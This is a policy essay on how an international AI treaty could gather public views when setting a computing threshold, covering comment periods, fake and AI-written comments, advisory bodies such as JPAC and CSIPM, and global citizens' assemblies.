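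Algorithms would keep improving during the comment period. If the computation needed for a given capability falls steadily to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it drops to 3^(−109/365), or about 72%, in the 109 days between the opening of the British consultation and the reply. A limit of 3 × 10²³ FLOP would then permit as much capability when adopted as 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP did when the draft came out. The experts could allow for this by proposing 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP in the draft. The old, looser limit would still apply while people commented, but the new one would be as strict as intended when it was adopted.

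### The OECD's consultation on AI thresholds

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has already asked the public about thresholds for AI. It opened a consultation on its website on 26 July 2024, with a deadline of 10 September that it later extended to 1 October. The call for comments, the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put six open questions:

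- which publications on the subject people had found useful;
- how far thresholds based on computing power are appropriate;
- what other types of threshold would be valuable;
- how governments or companies could set thresholds and measure systems against them;
- what requirements should apply to systems above a threshold;
- what else the OECD should keep in mind.

Forty-five people answered the public consultation in 67 days. Two analysts sorted the answers by topic, first separately and then together, and counted how many people made each point. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results alongside a survey of 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society. Survey invitations went to 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

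The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly opposed letting only AI companies set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting only governments set them (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academia, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

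Computing thresholds divided the surveyed experts more than any other topic. Respondents from the private sector leaned against using them to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others leaned in favour (0.79). The experts broadly agreed, however, that computation alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). In the public consultation, 25 participants called computation an imperfect proxy for risk, 26 wanted computing thresholds used only in combination with other kinds of threshold, and three thought computing thresholds were enough on their own. These results pose a problem for the treaty drafts that would ban training runs on the basis of computation alone.

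The experts favored input from the general public (0.66) less than input from academic institutions (1.43), civil society (1.28), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04), and some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. They were neutral (−0.02) on using the risks people take in everyday activities, such as driving, to set acceptable risk. That may reflect doubts about the method more than about the public, since a person's decision to drive is weak evidence of the danger they would accept from a company's AI model.

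None of the six public questions asked how much risk people would accept, so the consultation collected more views on how to measure danger than on how much to allow. The first question, about useful publications, suited specialists, and participants recommended 79 sources, including 37 academic papers. At least three of the 45 participants had also taken the expert survey.

The OECD promised to use the answers in further research and in products for policymakers and industry. Schuett and colleagues published their paper in August 2025, ten months after the consultation closed, and offered it as evidence for policy discussions. The consultation was useful as research, but the OECD had not proposed a threshold, so it had no draft to revise in response to comments and no decision to explain afterwards.

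### Whether comments change decisions

Researchers disagree about how much comments matter, and most of the research comes from the United States. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew with businesses' share of the comments. Businesses sent more than 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%, according to an account of the study by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

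Language models now let researchers compare far more text. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies since 2016 and used models to match them with individual provisions in the draft and final rules. Agencies copied wording directly into the final text from 11% of the comments on provisions they modified, and adopted the substance of another 12% in their own words. For provisions new in the final rule, the figures were 26% and 32%. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of the cases the models had marked as direct borrowing.

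These shares leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so the average comment has a much lower chance of success. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of all comments to an agency response. When agencies did respond, they agreed with 25% of the comments, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Most of the other responses only acknowledged the comment or left the agency's position unclear.

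Other studies found less influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites an analysis by Love of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 12,243 obligations, such as limits, deadlines and reporting duties, in draft rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference shrank and could have been due to chance. The agency also made most of its revisions to obligations that nobody had commented on.

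The two recent studies conflict less than they appear to. Spangher and colleagues searched only the text that had changed for commenters' words, whereas Fan and Yao examined all the obligations and tested whether comments predicted which would change. An agency may decide for its own reasons to rework a provision and then borrow wording from a comment. It may also have reached the same wording independently, which comparing texts cannot rule out.

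This suggests that comments on a computing threshold would affect the details more than the number. A comment pointing out that the counting rules miss a certain kind of training run gives the experts something they can use in the text, while a request to halve the limit gives them only a preference unless it comes with new evidence. Fan and Yao also found that the agency revised obligations that had drawn opposition about as often as those that had drawn support (62% and 68%), which suggests that it did not simply add up the preferences.

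Much of the influence on a decision may come before the public sees a draft. Yackee describes studies of 36 US Department of Transportation rules in which interest groups took part while officials were still developing the proposals. These early participants appeared to shape the drafts and block some rules they didn't want. After the comment period, the White House reviews important rules and often changes them. A treaty body that wanted its comment period to matter would therefore need to disclose its early meetings with companies and governments, and explain any changes its political organs made after comments closed.

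### Whose arguments reach the experts

Taking part takes time and money. A person has to know that a body is preparing a decision, find out when and how to comment, and understand the draft. Companies can pay staff to do this. Yackee cites a study of financial regulation which found that fewer kinds of participants took part as the rules became more technical, and measuring AI training is highly technical.

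Commenters also make different kinds of arguments. According to Spangher and colleagues, 63% of industry's claims were mainly about costs and other economic effects, and 67% of law firms' claims were about legal authority. Individuals' claims ranged across the environment (35%), public health (20%), fairness (12%) and other concerns. US agencies have to weigh costs and defend their rules in court, so they have strong reasons to answer economic and legal points. Yackee also cites research by Jewell and Bero which suggests that officials pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral and personal ones.

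A normal comment period favours people who can dispute the experts' estimate of the danger, and for AI these people often work for the companies that the draft decision would restrict. This is a serious weakness for decisions about catastrophic risk, because how much danger is acceptable and who should bear it are moral questions. The treaty body could reduce the problem by asking separately how large the danger is and whether it is acceptable, and answering each set of comments in its own part of the written response. Its experts could then no longer dismiss a moral objection for containing no data.

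In a study of Department of Transportation rules, Yackee found that companies participated heavily and seemed to influence some rules, but did not dominate. State and local governments may have helped prevent companies from dominating by giving officials another source of information. Under a treaty, governments of countries without large AI companies could do the same if they had the staff to write detailed comments. Mass campaigns are a less certain way to counter business influence. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that coalitions do better when they bring in more members of Congress, but that legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

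An international comment period would also draw many more comments from some countries than from others. In the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues, two thirds of the respondents who gave their location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. To post in the public consultation, people had to log in with an account from a company such as Google, Microsoft or Apple, or register with a commenting service. Even a national agency can make participation awkward. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government, found that people who could not attend the tax authority's hearings in Washington could join only by telephone.

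A treaty body could translate the draft and its summary, accept comments in any language, and let people submit them through national offices or local organisations. It could also publish the number of comments from each region and extend the comment period in regions that sent few. These measures would bring in more people, and the experts could learn of objections they had missed. But because respondents would still be self-selected, their comments could not be used to estimate how common those objections are in the wider population.

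### Fake and machine-written comments

The most notorious case of mass commenting came in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* counts almost 22 million submissions by the deadline, of which about 6% were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second.

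Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) reported that the New York Attorney General later traced many of the comments to two sources. A campaign led by broadband companies against net neutrality produced over 8.5 million comments. Firms that were paid to gather supporters submitted many of these under real people's names without their knowledge. One computer science student used software to send over seven million comments supporting net neutrality, with invented names and addresses. Together, the two sources account for about 70% of the comments.

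Fake submissions can also make public opinion look like its opposite. In Britain's smoking and vaping consultation, the health department excluded 76% of submissions as the work of bots, leaving 28,000 valid responses, according to a study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore announced in the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the department flagged 90,835 of 118,756 responses. Nearly all of the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and counting them would have changed the headline result. The researchers could not identify the sender or independently check the department's classification.

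The flagged responses contained only ticked boxes, so a simple script could have produced them, though some press reports attributed them to AI bots. Almost all of them answered the same three questions, which probably made them easier to detect.

A comment count can be inflated without fake comments. The US government's comment website let people who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a land management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026.

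Evidence on AI-written text is more mixed. Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), reported large AI-assisted campaigns on energy projects and environmental rules. In July 2026, GAO found that AI-written comments made it harder for the US tax authority to spot duplicates. But the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran an AI detector on two recent FCC proceedings and found very few machine-written comments. One of the proceedings had only 61 comments in total, so it was an unlikely target for automated campaigns. Controversial proposals, such as a limit on the largest AI companies, are likely to attract far more automated text.

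AI can distort the record even when everyone who uses it is honest. Spangher and colleagues asked several language models to comment on 558 proposed rules. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a point that real commenters had made. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% of people's claims, and mostly suggested modifications. It also rarely argued from personal experience or moral principle. Newer models may do better, and someone who tells a model what they think will probably get a comment that reflects it. But if many people asked a model to comment on a draft threshold without giving their own views, the experts would receive many moderate procedural suggestions and few statements that the risk is unacceptable at any level.

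### Defences against a flood

Governments have been slow to respond. Revesz (2024), in *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process*, described a presidential order to consider guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. In 2026, GAO found that the IRS still had no policy on mass or AI-assisted comments, although one of the agency's 2023 proposals had drawn more than 44,000 comments, according to CFO Brew's *IRS turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments*. H.R. 9643, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), includes provisions for labelling mass comments and for agency policies on posting and considering computer-generated ones.

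Some agencies already use AI to sort public comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a rule. US law requires agencies to base their decisions on reasoning, and they may struggle to show that they did if nobody can explain how the software classified the comments. A treaty body would have the same difficulty showing its reasoning to its members and the public. At a minimum, staff should check a sample of the results and publish the error rate.

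Screening out all comments that look machine-written would be a mistake for an international body. Many people would use AI to translate their views or to write in a language they know poorly, and these are often people who would not otherwise comment. Identity checks catch invented names more reliably, but they exclude people without documents and put critics of repressive governments at risk.

A better defence is to give no weight to the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US law does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments, and that the few substantive ones often matter more for improving a rule. If the experts answer each distinct argument once, submitting it a million times gives it no extra weight. The treaty body should avoid publishing a running total, because that encourages people to inflate it, and should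 never present the balance of comments as a measure of public opinion.

A flood of comments would still take time to sort. Software can easily group identical letters, but Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that AI can make each comment different enough to defeat the usual tools. That would appeal to anyone who wants to delay a rule. A company with a large training run under way, for example, could gain a great deal from a few extra weeks. The treaty could remove most of that gain by fixing the reply date in advance, however many comments arrive, and by letting officials answer similar comments together, as US agencies already do.

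## Standing bodies that hold public events and report public views

A comment period mostly reaches people who already follow a treaty body and have time to write. A treaty can also set up a permanent subsidiary body to seek out everyone else. It would hold hearings, collect views and report them to the officials who make decisions. Wilson's 2013 plan included such a body but did not settle who would sit on it or pay for it.

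Two existing bodies have done similar work for years. The Joint Public Advisory Committee (JPAC) advises the top environmental officials of Canada, Mexico and the United States, and comes closest to Wilson's idea. The Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism (CSIPM) speaks for small farmers, fishers, consumers and other groups in the UN Committee on World Food Security. Both bodies deal with subjects that are less secret than advanced AI and mostly less urgent, but their records show what public advice costs to gather and what officials do with it.

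### Mandate and members

The founding text has to specify what the body may do, who sits on it, who funds it, which events it holds, who receives its reports and whether anyone must respond to them.

JPAC began in 1994 as part of the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, which the three countries created alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The commission also has a secretariat and a Council of environment ministers or their equivalents. A new treaty, the *Agreement on Environmental Cooperation*, has governed the commission since 2020. It allows JPAC to advise the Council on anything within the agreement's scope. JPAC must also help promote public participation and consult the Council when planning its year.

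The original agreement also required the secretariat to send JPAC the commission's proposed work programme, budget and draft annual report at the same time as the Council received them. The 2020 agreement's article on JPAC doesn't repeat this requirement, although older procedures continue where they fit the new text. An AI treaty should state it explicitly, because a public body that sees a draft threshold late has little chance of changing it.

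Each government appoints three of JPAC's nine members for four years and can reappoint them once. Governments must seek a diverse pool of candidates, including private citizens and young people, but they mostly choose professionals. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Joint Public Advisory Committee* page lists at least four members with university posts and two who head companies. Canada and Chile have a committee of the same name, and one of its two Canadian members is an executive at the investment research firm MSCI, according to the Canada-Chile Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *JPAC Members Biographies* (2025). Members with these backgrounds can follow a technical report, but they are not a cross-section of the public.

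CSIPM has been open to any civil society organisation that works on food security and nutrition since its founding in 2010, and governments do not choose who takes part. A presentation by CSM (2020), as the mechanism was then called, lists 11 constituencies, such as landless people, fisherfolk and youth, and 17 subregions. A coordination committee represents them. Its members for 2024–2026 include four people for smallholders and family farmers, and two each for pastoralists, fisherfolk, Indigenous Peoples and consumers (CSIPM, 2026).

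Only member states can vote in the Committee on World Food Security. According to a presentation by the committee, the Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism (CSIPM) can speak in plenary, help prepare meetings and agendas, and submit documents and formal proposals. NGOs have much less access at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where they share one hour of speaking time.

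Constituencies based on livelihoods suit food policy, because a rule on land or fishing affects some occupations far more than others. The people exposed to a catastrophe from AI have no occupation in common, so seats for world regions would suit an AI treaty better. Regional seats would also ensure that countries without large AI companies were represented.

### Money

JPAC cost C$538,393 in 2025, or 3.7% of the commission's C$14.5 million in spending, according to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Annual Report 2025*. The accounts list staff salaries separately, so the full cost is probably higher.

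The three governments pay equal shares of the commission's budget, so JPAC doesn't have to raise its own funds, but it depends on all three staying. On 7 January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the commission, according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). Canada and Mexico promised to keep the commission going. If American payments stop, the commission will lose a third of its regular income, and JPAC may lose a third of its members.

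CSIPM spent €434,198 in 2024. The Committee on World Food Security's *CFS Annual Progress Report 2025* (2025) breaks this down:

| Purpose | Euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 180,113 | 41% |
| Yearly meetings and the food committee's plenary | 120,828 | 28% |
| Policy working groups and other global meetings | 88,454 | 20% |
| Meetings of the food committee's advisory group | 31,618 | 7% |
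| Follow-up of decisions and contact with other forums | 13,185 | 3% |

Small farmers' representation in the food committee depends on money from Switzerland, the European Union, Germany, France and several NGOs, all of which could stop giving. Companies can pay for their own representation through a parallel body, the Private Sector Mechanism. Its estimated income in 2024 was $455,502, more than half of it from membership fees.

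An AI treaty would probably face an even wider gap, since the companies it would regulate are among the richest in the world. Its public body should have a fixed share of the treaty's regular budget. Donations could pay for extra events, but not for the staff who write the report.

### Events and reports

JPAC held two public forums in 2025. The first, in Mexico City in July, drew 465 people, 249 of them online, to discuss the reuse of materials and nature-based protection of the environment. The second, in Montreal in December, drew 200 people to discuss lasting pollutants such as pesticides and microplastics.

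The audience in Mexico City was not typical of the public. Government accounted for 36.9% of participants, NGOs for 24.5%, academia for 21% and individuals for 11.8%. (Some people evidently counted in more than one category, because the full list adds up to more than 100%.) In Montreal, individuals made up 36.5%, although academics were the largest group. JPAC tried small roundtables there, which give people more chance to talk than a panel with questions at the end.

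After a forum, JPAC writes formal advice to the Council, but the time this takes varies widely. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Joint Public Advisory Committee Submits Advice to Council* (2021) announced advice on 20 July that drew on an online consultation in May and June. The advice from the Mexico City forum took three months. JPAC discussed the region's environmental goals for 2030 at a forum on 4–5 December 2024 but dated its advice 8 October 2025, a ten-month delay that would be too slow for a threshold that changes every year.

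According to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Announcing the Latest Recommendations to the CEC Council*, the advice on the 2030 goals covered seven areas, including access to data, transport, finance and the role of local governments. Officials can easily welcome such a list without taking any specific action. In *The JPAC at Ten*, an independent review of JPAC's first decade, Dannenmaier (2005) found that the committee contributed most when it focused on a defined set of issues. A public body under an AI treaty could do this by asking the same few questions at every hearing, such as what yearly chance of catastrophe people would accept and for what benefits.

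CSIPM times its main event to a decision by the food committee. It held a two-day gathering in Rome before the committee's plenary of October 2026, and more than 130 delegates from 98 organisations in 38 countries then took part in the plenary, according to CSIPM (2026). CSIPM's policy working groups follow each of the committee's negotiations during the rest of the year.

Both bodies mainly address governments. The food committee's expert panel runs its own consultations. In 2025 it took comments on a draft report for 28 days and received 62 contributions from 29 countries. In an AI treaty, the public body should report both to the experts who estimate the danger and to the governments that decide how much of it to accept. Otherwise the experts might decide in their draft how much risk is acceptable before they hear any public views.

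### Advice that officials followed and advice they ignored

JPAC did well on children's health. After Canada's environment minister raised the subject in 1999, the Council asked JPAC whether existing programmes could address it at little extra cost. JPAC held a public dialogue and recommended involving the three countries' health ministers. The Council responded in part by setting up an expert board, which worked with JPAC on a plan to study diesel fumes and breathing problems. In 2001 the Council approved the plan, which included a pilot project at border crossings.

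JPAC's advice on citizen submissions fared much worse. Under the original agreement, anyone living in one of the three countries could file a submission alleging that a government was failing to enforce its environmental law. If two of the three Council members agreed, the secretariat would investigate and write up the facts. Council members could therefore vote on whether to investigate their own governments.

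In 1997, the governments began to review the guidelines for submissions, two months after they received the first of these factual records. An outside committee recommended in June 1998 that the process stay as it was, and JPAC asked the Council to drop the review. The Council approved draft changes anyway and kept them from the public for several months. It then asked for a workshop, which JPAC hosted in Mérida, Mexico, in January 1999. Participants went through the draft line by line, and JPAC advised the Council to reject it, but the Council adopted it in June.

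A year later, the Council asked JPAC to study the process and give reasoned advice. JPAC reported in June 2001 that submissions had taken 18 months on average, and it proposed time limits that would cut this to five or six months. JPAC also wanted citizens to be able to respond to new information from the government they had accused. The Council took steps to speed up the reviews, but rejected the right to respond because it would make the process "more adversarial".

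By then JPAC and the Council were in a more serious dispute, because the Council had begun to narrow investigations of widespread failures to a few selected sites and had asked to see the secretariat's work plans in advance. JPAC objected in September 2001. The Council said in February 2002 that it would reply after the cases in question had ended. It replied in June 2004, 32 months after the first objection, and kept its power to narrow investigations.

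Dannenmaier concluded that JPAC had lost more arguments over submissions than it had won, but that its persistence had still improved the process. The losses are well documented, but the improvement is harder to check because nobody knows what the Council would have done without JPAC's pressure.

In these cases the Council took advice that helped it do what it already wanted and resisted advice that would have limited its power. JPAC's other work fits this pattern. When it asked for research on a NAFTA rule that let investors seek compensation for some environmental regulations, the Council replied that the subject fell outside the work plan. The commission also has a group of experts on Indigenous ecological knowledge, and in January 2025 senior officials adopted the principles the group proposed. These cover how the commission uses such knowledge in its own work, so they place little burden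 on the governments.

CSIPM's influence is harder to measure. The food committee's report says that CSIPM ensured that talks on feeding cities recognized the role of local governments, community-supported agriculture and food sovereignty. This probably reflects CSIPM's own account, and many other participants were also pressing their views. But CSIPM could comment on each new draft while governments were still negotiating, whereas JPAC often sent a letter and waited.

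A computing threshold would be a harder test for a public body than any of these subjects, because countries with large AI companies could lose a great deal from a low limit and would have strong reasons to ignore advice in favour of it.

### Three places to put the body

A treaty could leave public events to its secretariat, create an independent committee or let civil society run its own mechanism.

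| Location | Example | Who chooses the people | Known yearly cost | Access to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the secretariat | Outreach and engagement staff of the North American commission | The head of the secretariat | C$616,140 in 2025, salaries listed separately | Staff work directly with the Council and its committees |
| Independent committee | JPAC | Governments | C$538,393 in 2025, salaries listed separately | Written advice and private meetings with the Council |
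| Run by civil society | CSIPM | Participating organisations | €434,198 in 2024, including its secretariat | Speeches and formal proposals, but no vote |

The costs are similar, so the choice depends more on independence and access. A secretariat can arrange translation, venues and websites without building a new organisation. But its staff take orders from governments, and they would have to report criticism of drafts their own colleagues had written. When the Council asked to see the work plans for investigations, JPAC could protest in public, which would have been much harder for the secretariat's staff.

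JPAC has some independence and good access to officials. Its members take no instructions from governments, and in 2025 its chair took part in six meetings with the officials who stand in for the ministers. However, Dannenmaier found that some NGOs saw JPAC as almost a government body, and that people inside and outside it disagreed about whether it should act as a watchdog or a partner. Several felt that its persistence over citizen submissions had done more harm than good.

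CSIPM is freer to choose its own people and positions. But like other stakeholders, it can speak only for people represented by an organisation. If campaign groups ran the body alone, governments could also dismiss its report as more lobbying.

An independent committee is the best choice for an AI treaty, if governments do not appoint its members. Civil society could elect some of them, as in CSIPM, and the rest could be chosen at random. The committee should employ its own report writers but could leave translation and bookings to the secretariat.

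### Ways such a body can fail

Critics might doubt that these bodies act on what the public tells them. After the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage. They described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). Participants also wanted to know how the UN used their submissions. Even JPAC, which has a formal right to advise ministers, can't make them reply, because its article in the 2020 agreement sets no duty to do so. A separate article does ask each government to consider its own public's views on the work programme and respond to them.

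The remedy is a deadline for replies and a duty to give reasons. A table from the Commission for Environmental Cooperation sets JPAC's advice beside the Council's replies, which is a good idea because anyone can see which points officials left out. But the table also shows that the Council took from May to October 2015 to answer one piece of advice, and five months is too long for a yearly threshold. A deadline would stop governments from putting off an awkward answer until the decision no longer mattered, though they would still be free to disagree with the public.

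Professional advocates could also take over the hearings. During JPAC's first decade, 55% of the people at its meetings came from NGOs, 7% from companies and 5% from Indigenous communities. Advocates often know a subject well, and silencing them would make the hearings worse, but officials may mistake their views for everyone's. The committee could report the views of organisations and individuals separately, pay the travel costs of people who have no employer to cover them, and fill half of its seats by lot. These steps would not make its hearings representative of the public, and a citizens' assembly is better suited to that purpose.

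A treaty body may also count publicity as participation. In 2025 the North American commission recorded 1,245 media items with a potential reach of 1.4 billion views, but only 665 people registered as participants in JPAC's two forums. Publicity can bring people to a hearing, but officials can't learn people's views from it. Wilson's plan invited some confusion between the two tasks by suggesting that one subsidiary body might both inform the public and collect its views. Staff whose job is to build support for a treaty may be reluctant to report that people dislike it. The two tasks should have separate staff and budgets, and the committee's yearly report should count the recommendations that officials answered, not the people who saw an advertisement.

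Authoritarian governments are the hardest problem. If each state appoints its own members, as in JPAC, a government can send loyal officials and call them citizens, or send nobody. Even two democracies, Canada and Mexico, had appointments pending when JPAC wrote to the Council about them in December 2015 (Commission for Environmental Cooperation, 2015). Letting other governments veto candidates would be no better, as the rejection of NGOs at the OPCW shows.

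Regional seats would help, because no single government could control them. An outside auditor could supervise the random draw, and the committee itself could fill any seat left empty for three months. People should also be able to give evidence without having their names published. These measures would not protect a member who returned home to a government that punishes criticism. The committee could let such members take part under a pseudonym or withdraw without giving a reason. It should also record in its report where people could not speak freely.

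### An illustrative mandate and timetable

The mandate below is an example for a treaty with an expert body, an executive council and a yearly conference of the parties. No government or organisation has proposed it. The budget share is slightly larger than JPAC's, and the right to see drafts comes from JPAC's original agreement.

1. The Public Committee is a permanent subsidiary body. It takes no instructions from any government, company or other treaty body.
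2. The committee has 20 members, four from each of five world regions. In each region, an independent auditor draws two residents by lot and civil society organisations elect two. Members serve one four-year term and choose their own chair. Employees of governments and AI developers may not serve.
3. The committee receives 4% of the treaty's regular budget and hires its own staff. The treaty's publicity has a separate budget.
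4. The committee holds at least one public hearing in each region every year. It pays for interpretation and for the travel of people who could not otherwise attend, and it accepts anonymous statements.
5. The secretariat sends the committee draft decisions and the evidence for them when it sends them to the council. It may remove secret material, but must say what kind and why.
6. The committee reports separately on how large people think the danger is, how much danger they would accept and who should bear it. It includes minority views and describes who took part.
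7. Within 60 days, the expert body answers each recommendation about the size of the danger, and the council answers the rest. They accept or reject each one and publish their reasons. If either misses the deadline, the committee may address the council in public before it votes.

The timetable allows two months between the last hearing and the final report, a little less than JPAC needed after its Mexico City forum. It also allows eight weeks for comments on the draft threshold.

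| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The expert body publishes its questions for the yearly review and a summary of the evidence. The committee announces its hearings. |
| 2–3 | The committee holds five regional hearings and collects written and recorded statements. |
| 4 | The committee publishes a draft report, and participants have two weeks to correct it. |
| 5 | The committee sends its final report to the expert body and the council. |
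| 6–7 | Both publish their answers. The expert body then publishes a draft threshold. |
| 8–9 | Anyone may comment on the draft for eight weeks. |
| 10 | The expert body answers the comments and revises the draft. The committee gives its opinion on the result. |
| 11 | The council votes and publishes its reasons. |
| 12 | The conference of the parties hears the committee's yearly report, including a list of unanswered recommendations. |

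If the experts revised the threshold more than once a year, they would have to explain how each revision took into account the committee's latest report on acceptable risk.

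## Global citizens' assemblies

People choose whether to attend a hearing, so even a well-run public committee mostly hears from those who already care about its subject. A citizens' assembly reduces this bias by sortition, or choosing members by lot, usually with adjustments to match the population. The members hear experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. Most assemblies serve a single city or country. The few worldwide trials so far have mainly dealt with the environment, and they show what an assembly on AI would involve.

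### From a world map to a hundred people

In 2021, civil society groups ran the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis before and after COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. It was the first assembly to bring randomly selected people from around the world into the same discussions. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, using interviews, surveys and recordings. Their report is quite critical, although they had some ties to the project. Nicole Curato's research centre was a founding partner, Curato had chaired an advisory committee, and another evaluator had taken notes in a discussion group.

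No register lists all the world's residents, so the organisers drew places before people. In July 2021 they used a computer program to pick 100 points on the world map. According to Carnegie Endowment (2023), they based the draw on NASA population density data, so crowded areas were more likely to be picked. They published the code and streamed the draw online.

The organisers then looked for a local organisation near each point to be its "community host". Hosts were supposed to recruit four to six candidates within 200 kilometres, ideally by knocking on doors, and to avoid people they knew. This produced a pool of 675 people. A second draw selected one person from each place, so that the 100 members resembled the world's population in sex, age, schooling and attitude to climate change. The match was close. Thirty-two members had left school before the age of 12 or never attended, compared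 with 32.5% of people worldwide. Sixty considered climate change a global crisis, 32 did not, and eight did not know.

Recruitment was less random than it appears from these figures. Pandemic rules often prevented hosts from knocking on doors. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite random people to a political event. Some hosts recruited relatives of friends or people they knew from work. Curato and colleagues point out that this favours people with connections to NGOs, a bias that a lottery should remove. Matching the members by age and schooling does not correct it.

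The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator and a notetaker. English was the common language. Hosts or translators interpreted for members who did not speak it, though the quality of interpretation varied. Hosts also arranged computers, internet access and payment. On Saturdays all the members met at noon UTC, the least inconvenient time across their time zones.

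Nine experts advised on the question, the speakers and the reading material. Eighteen speakers gave evidence, mostly in recorded videos, so members had little chance to question them. Editors combined the groups' notes into a draft declaration, which the members approved by majority vote just before COP26. The members amended it after the conference and approved the final version in December.

### What 100 seats can represent

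China had 18.2% of the world's population in 2020 and India 17.8%, so each country's fair share of the 100 seats was 18, which is what it got. An unrestricted draw could easily have given China 14 or 22, but the organisers had set caps to keep populous countries from getting too many. The United States got five seats and the United Kingdom one.

A country of ten million people has about 0.13% of the world's 7.8 billion, which entitles it to 0.13 seats. Its chance of getting at least one seat in 100 independent draws is

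1 − (1 − 0.0013)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12

so it would have a member in roughly one assembly out of eight. Azerbaijan, which is about that size, was lucky in 2021. An assembly with one seat for every ten million people would need about 780 members. Even large countries can miss out. Japan and Mexico each have more than 120 million people, but neither had a member in 2021. Nor did Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change.

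The sample is also too small to measure opinion precisely. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen members support a proposal, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so support among all the world's people, if they had gone through the same process, could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. For the 18 members from China alone, the margin can reach 23 points, so their votes are not a reliable measure of Chinese opinion. An opinion that 1% of people hold has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. In practice the uncertainty is larger, because hosts did not recruit purely at random and people could decline.

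A treaty body should therefore not use an assembly of this size to settle a close vote between two computing limits or to find out what each country wants. An assembly is better suited to showing which arguments persuade people in very different circumstances, and whether most of them can agree after hearing the evidence. If 90 out of 100 members refused to accept a yearly chance of catastrophe above one in a million, sampling error could not explain so large a majority.

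### Three trials at the climate talks

The first worldwide trial avoided translation between members by holding separate meetings in each country. The Danish Board of Technology's *WWViews* reports that about 4,000 people in 38 countries met on 26 September 2009 for World Wide Views on Global Warming. They received the same kind of balanced information, discussed it for a day and gave their views on the main issues in that year's UN climate negotiations. Each meeting had about 100 participants, whom the organisers chose to reflect their region's mix of age, gender, occupation and education, according to WWViews' *Policy Report*. Even a small country could therefore have enough participants for a national assembly, but people from different countries never had to answer each other's arguments.

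The organisers presented the results at the UN conference in Copenhagen that December, but the results had little impact on the negotiations or the media. Many others were competing for attention at the conference, which more than 25,000 people attended (Riedy and Herriman, 2011, *Deliberative Mini-publics and the Global Deliberative System*).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and COP26 president Alok Sharma praised the 2021 assembly, and its organisers got speaking slots at five events for accredited participants. But Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced climate policy. No public authority had commissioned the assembly or promised to respond to it, and some organisers had assumed from the start that governments would ignore it. Members finished their draft just before negotiations began, which left almost no time to lobby delegates.

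The question was also too broad. It asked how humanity could tackle the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively, which does not correspond to any decision on a conference agenda, and the answers were just as broad. Curato and colleagues suggested that a future assembly could address one item that governments are negotiating.

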